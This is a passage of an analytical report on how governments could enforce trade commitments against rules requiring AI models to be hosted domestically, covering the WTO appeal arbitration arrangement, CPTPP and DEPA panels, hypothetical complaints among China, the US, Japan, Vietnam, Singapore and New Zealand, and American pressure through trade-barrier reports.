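Some members have restored an appeal stage among themselves. They set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) in 2020 under Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules, which lets governments agree to arbitration. Arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear the appeals, and their awards bind the parties without a vote in the Dispute Settlement Body.

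Cambodia joined the arrangement in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026) reports that it now has 62 members, counting the EU and each of its 27 states separately, and that they account for 60.4% of world trade. The ministers' statement in the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) lists all the members outside the EU except Cambodia. In Asia and the Pacific they are China, Hong Kong, Macao, Japan, Vietnam, Malaysia, Singapore, the Philippines, Pakistan, Australia and New Zealand. In the Americas they are Canada, Mexico, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay, Uruguay, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Barbados. In Europe they are the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Ukraine, Moldova and Montenegro. Benin is the only African member.

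Every CPTPP party except Brunei therefore belongs. The United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Russia do not.

### Reform talks

WTO members missed their own 2024 deadline for repairing dispute settlement. In September 2026, Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) showed no reported movement on any part of the subject since December 2024. The March ministerial conference agreed only to keep talking, according to Elms's *The WTO Limps Out of MC14* (2026). In October, Norway's ambassador, a former coordinator of the reform talks, told colleagues that he was "not really" optimistic (Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026)).

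The new chair of the Dispute Settlement Body moved to restart the talks in May, and members have since held information sessions. The session on 27 October covered the idea of making panel reports final. Final reports would help complainants against the United States more than any other idea under discussion, because they would end appeals into the void. The United States is unlikely to accept the change for security disputes, which it says panels cannot review.

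### What a binding WTO ruling achieves

The online betting dispute shows how little a small country may gain from winning. After losing to Antigua, the United States kept its betting laws, began withdrawing its commitment on gambling services, and negotiated compensation with other members, as the GATS allows. In 2007 an arbitrator put Antigua's loss at $21 million a year, against the $3.4 billion it had claimed, and allowed it to retaliate by suspending protection of American intellectual property. Antigua has not done so.

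A government determined to keep its home-hosting rule could likewise withdraw its commitment on data processing. It would have to compensate the affected members, and the compensation would be large because the commitment is valuable.

Larger complainants can do more. The WTO has authorised the EU to take countermeasures against American duties on Spanish olives. That case could go through the ordinary procedure because the United States had not appealed the original panel report.

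### Panels under the CPTPP

The CPTPP has no appeal stage, and a defending government cannot prevent a panel from forming. Under Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, a panel is established as soon as the complainant delivers its request. Each side appoints one panellist within 20 days. If the defending government appoints nobody, the complainant chooses that panellist from lists set up in advance. If the two sides cannot agree on a chair, they normally draw one at random from a standing roster by day 60.

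The panel presents an initial report within 150 days of the last panelist's appointment and a final report 30 days later. Including consultations, a complainant can expect a ruling in about 300 days, or a little longer if the panel needs an extension. The panel can decide by majority vote.

The losing government must remove the breach "whenever possible" and, as a guideline, within 15 months. If it does not comply, the two sides negotiate compensation. If they fail to agree within 30 days, the winner may suspend trade benefits of equivalent value. It should first suspend benefits in the same field, probably services for a location rule, but it may turn to goods if staying in that field would be impracticable or ineffective. The losing government can ask the panel to reduce an excessive amount.

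The losing country can also pay to postpone suspension of its trade benefits, but it must present a plan for ending the breach. For example, if a hosting rule costs the winning country's cloud companies $40 million a year, the losing country can pay $20 million to avoid suspension for a year.

No panel appears to have ruled on Chapter 14, the electronic commerce chapter. The agreement's first panel, in 2023, dealt with New Zealand's complaint about Canada's dairy import quotas. New Zealand won on the main points, then complained that Canada had not complied, and the two settled in 2025.

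### Three complaints against the home-hosting rule

In each of these cases, the second country has adopted the home-hosting rule and the first one complains.

| Complaint | Main treaties | Claims open | Binding ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| China against the United States | GATS | Market access and national treatment | Only if the United States agrees not to appeal |
| Japan against Vietnam | CPTPP, GATS, RCEP | Server location and data transfers under the CPTPP, or the GATS claims | Yes, under the CPTPP or the MPIA |
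| Singapore against New Zealand | CPTPP, DEPA, GATS, RCEP | Server location and data transfers under the CPTPP or DEPA, or the GATS claims | Yes, under the CPTPP, DEPA or the MPIA |

China would have a good legal case. The United States has opened data processing to foreign suppliers, and it could not show an emergency on the facts of late 2026. The United States would appeal a ruling against it, as it did over the tax credits, and the dispute would stop there. China would gain a published finding to use in negotiations. If China retaliated on its own authority, it would break the WTO rule that members may not decide for themselves that another member has committed a breach.

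Japan could bring a case under either the CPTPP or the GATS, and its choice should depend on Vietnam's likely defence. If Vietnam pleaded privacy or another public policy, Japan would do better under the CPTPP, where it would not have to prove that a chatbot counts as data processing. If Vietnam pleaded security, Japan would probably do better under the GATS, because a GATS panel would require an emergency or a military link, while a CPTPP panel would probably check only for good faith. Japan would have to choose before requesting a panel, because a request under one treaty would prevent it from bringing the case under the other. Consultations would usually show which defence to expect.

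Until Vietnam joined the MPIA on 16 October 2025 (VGP's *Viet Nam joins WTO Multi-party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (2025)), it could block an adverse WTO panel ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear appeals. Article 14.18 of the CPTPP also protected Vietnam's existing data measures from disputes for two years, and side letters protected its cybersecurity law for longer, but both periods have ended.

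Singapore could choose among three treaties. DEPA's ban has been open to dispute settlement since the Protocol took effect in 2024, and New Zealand could not use its CPTPP sector reservations there. But DEPA contains no tariff commitments, so a winner would probably have less to withhold in retaliation. Singapore would therefore do better under the CPTPP unless a reservation blocked its claim. The two governments would very likely settle the matter in consultations.

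### Remedies when security excuses the measure

A government that loses to a security defence can still bring a non-violation complaint. Under GATS Article XXIII:3, it must show that the measure has taken away a benefit it could reasonably have expected from a specific commitment. A government challenging the home-hosting rule could argue that nobody who negotiated open cross-border data processing expected a government to require local servers. The defending government would reply that every member knew the treaty contained a security exception.

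No WTO panel appears to have upheld a non-violation complaint. After the US embargo of 1985, a GATT panel declined to rule on Nicaragua's complaint because trade between the two countries had already stopped, so allowing Nicaragua to withdraw its own commitments would have achieved nothing. A losing government can also block this kind of ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members, so the remedy is least useful against the country that invokes security most often.

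The CPTPP allows non-violation complaints about cross-border services and government procurement, but not about Chapter 14. A complainant that lost on server location would therefore have to base a non-violation claim on the services chapter. It could also bring one against the trusted-provider rule if the defending government had opened the procurement in question.

Some governments have retaliated without waiting for a ruling. In 2018 China, the EU, Turkey and others responded to American steel duties by raising their own duties on American goods. They argued that the steel duties were safeguards, which are emergency limits on imports that the GATT lets exporters answer by withdrawing equivalent concessions. The United States challenged China and Turkey, and panels rejected the argument in 2023 because the steel duties were not safeguards. The GATS has no safeguard clause, so a government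 whose AI companies lost a market could not make this argument.

In 2019 the trade lawyers Simon Lester and Huan Zhu proposed a similar right for security measures, with quick compensation or retaliation and no ruling on whether the security reason was genuine. Panels would avoid the question they find hardest, and a government using security as a pretext would face consequences. A government responding honestly to a real threat would face them too, and rich countries could bear them more easily than poor ones.

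### American pressure on localization

Large economies can also press a government directly. Each year USTR publishes the National Trade Estimate, a report on foreign barriers to American exports. *The Global Battle for Data Control* (Geist, 2026) found that the 2026 edition had about 50% more references to cloud and data localization than the previous one and was the first to use the term "sovereign cloud". The 2026 edition lists Canada's plan to keep government cloud data in the country under providers not subject to foreign access laws, and Japan's ¥72.5 billion subsidy programme for domestic AI infrastructure. The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) describes a new complaint that South Korea limited bids for AI chips and cloud services to Korean companies.

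Geist objects that the report treats any restriction that hurts American providers as a barrier, whether or not it has a security reason, and never mentions the CLOUD Act, which many of these countries are reacting to. This is a fair criticism of the report as a guide to trade law, because government cloud purchasing mostly falls outside GATS obligations and some of the listed countries never promised to allow foreign hosting.

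The report can be used as a bargaining tool even when there is no legal breach. It cites El Salvador as a success. The country used to require lenders to store credit histories on site, but now allows cloud storage after American officials raised the issue in trade talks.

USTR (2026) presents the new Agreements on Reciprocal Trade as the way to remove such barriers. By spring the United States had signed nine, including ones with Indonesia, Malaysia and Taiwan, and had announced frameworks with others, including the EU, Japan and Vietnam (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Impact of reciprocal trade agreements examined in annual trade barrier report* (2026)). In their October 2025 agreements, Malaysia and Cambodia promise not to discriminate against American digital services and to let business data cross "trusted borders". These clauses are vaguer than the CPTPP's ban on server-location requirements,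 but the United States can respond to a breach with tariffs without going to a dispute panel.

Brazil's case shows that resisting can lead to tariffs. In 2025 USTR opened an investigation of Brazilian policies, including those on digital trade, under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, and in 2026 the United States imposed a 25% duty on most Brazilian goods. Brazil asked for a WTO panel in November. Its membership in the MPIA does not help it in this dispute because the United States is not a member.

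These deals may help third countries. If Vietnam adopted the home-hosting rule and then exempted models hosted in the United States, Japan could demand the same treatment under the GATS most-favoured-nation obligation. Vietnam could refuse only if its deal with the United States opened trade in services broadly enough to count as a full trade agreement, which is unlikely.

### Whether the exceptions matter without enforcement

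A sceptic could conclude that the details of the exceptions are unimportant. The United States is home to most of the leading frontier developers, and it can appeal any WTO ruling against it. It has kept its steel duties and its Hong Kong marking rule despite losing, so whether rivalry with China counts as an emergency would probably make little difference to US policy. Other governments also appeal when it suits them. By mid-2026, import restrictions introduced since 2009 covered a record 21.3% of world imports (WTO (2026)), though that total includes measures that break no rule.

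This view is largely right for American location rules but wrong for disputes within the CPTPP or the MPIA, where a government that adopted the home-hosting rule could not escape a binding ruling. Such rulings have already changed policy. After losing the first MPIA appeal, over duties on frozen fries from Europe, Colombia told the WTO that it had removed the elements found inconsistent with the rules. An unadopted report can also have some effect. China and Turkey have repeatedly postponed adopting a panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric cars while they look for a settlement.

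Governments also behave as if the rules constrain them. If such rules had no effect, the United States would have had no reason to retreat from the WTO talks on server location in 2023, and RCEP's negotiators would have had no reason to make their security clause immune from challenge. Rangel and colleagues oppose the rules because they think the rules restrict data policy.

The effect on drafting is harder to judge, because a government may change its explanation for a rule without changing the rule. The EU's cloud proposal offers mixed evidence. The public order test limits how much of the public sector would have to exclude foreign-controlled providers, but the Commission has kept the extra points for European hardware.
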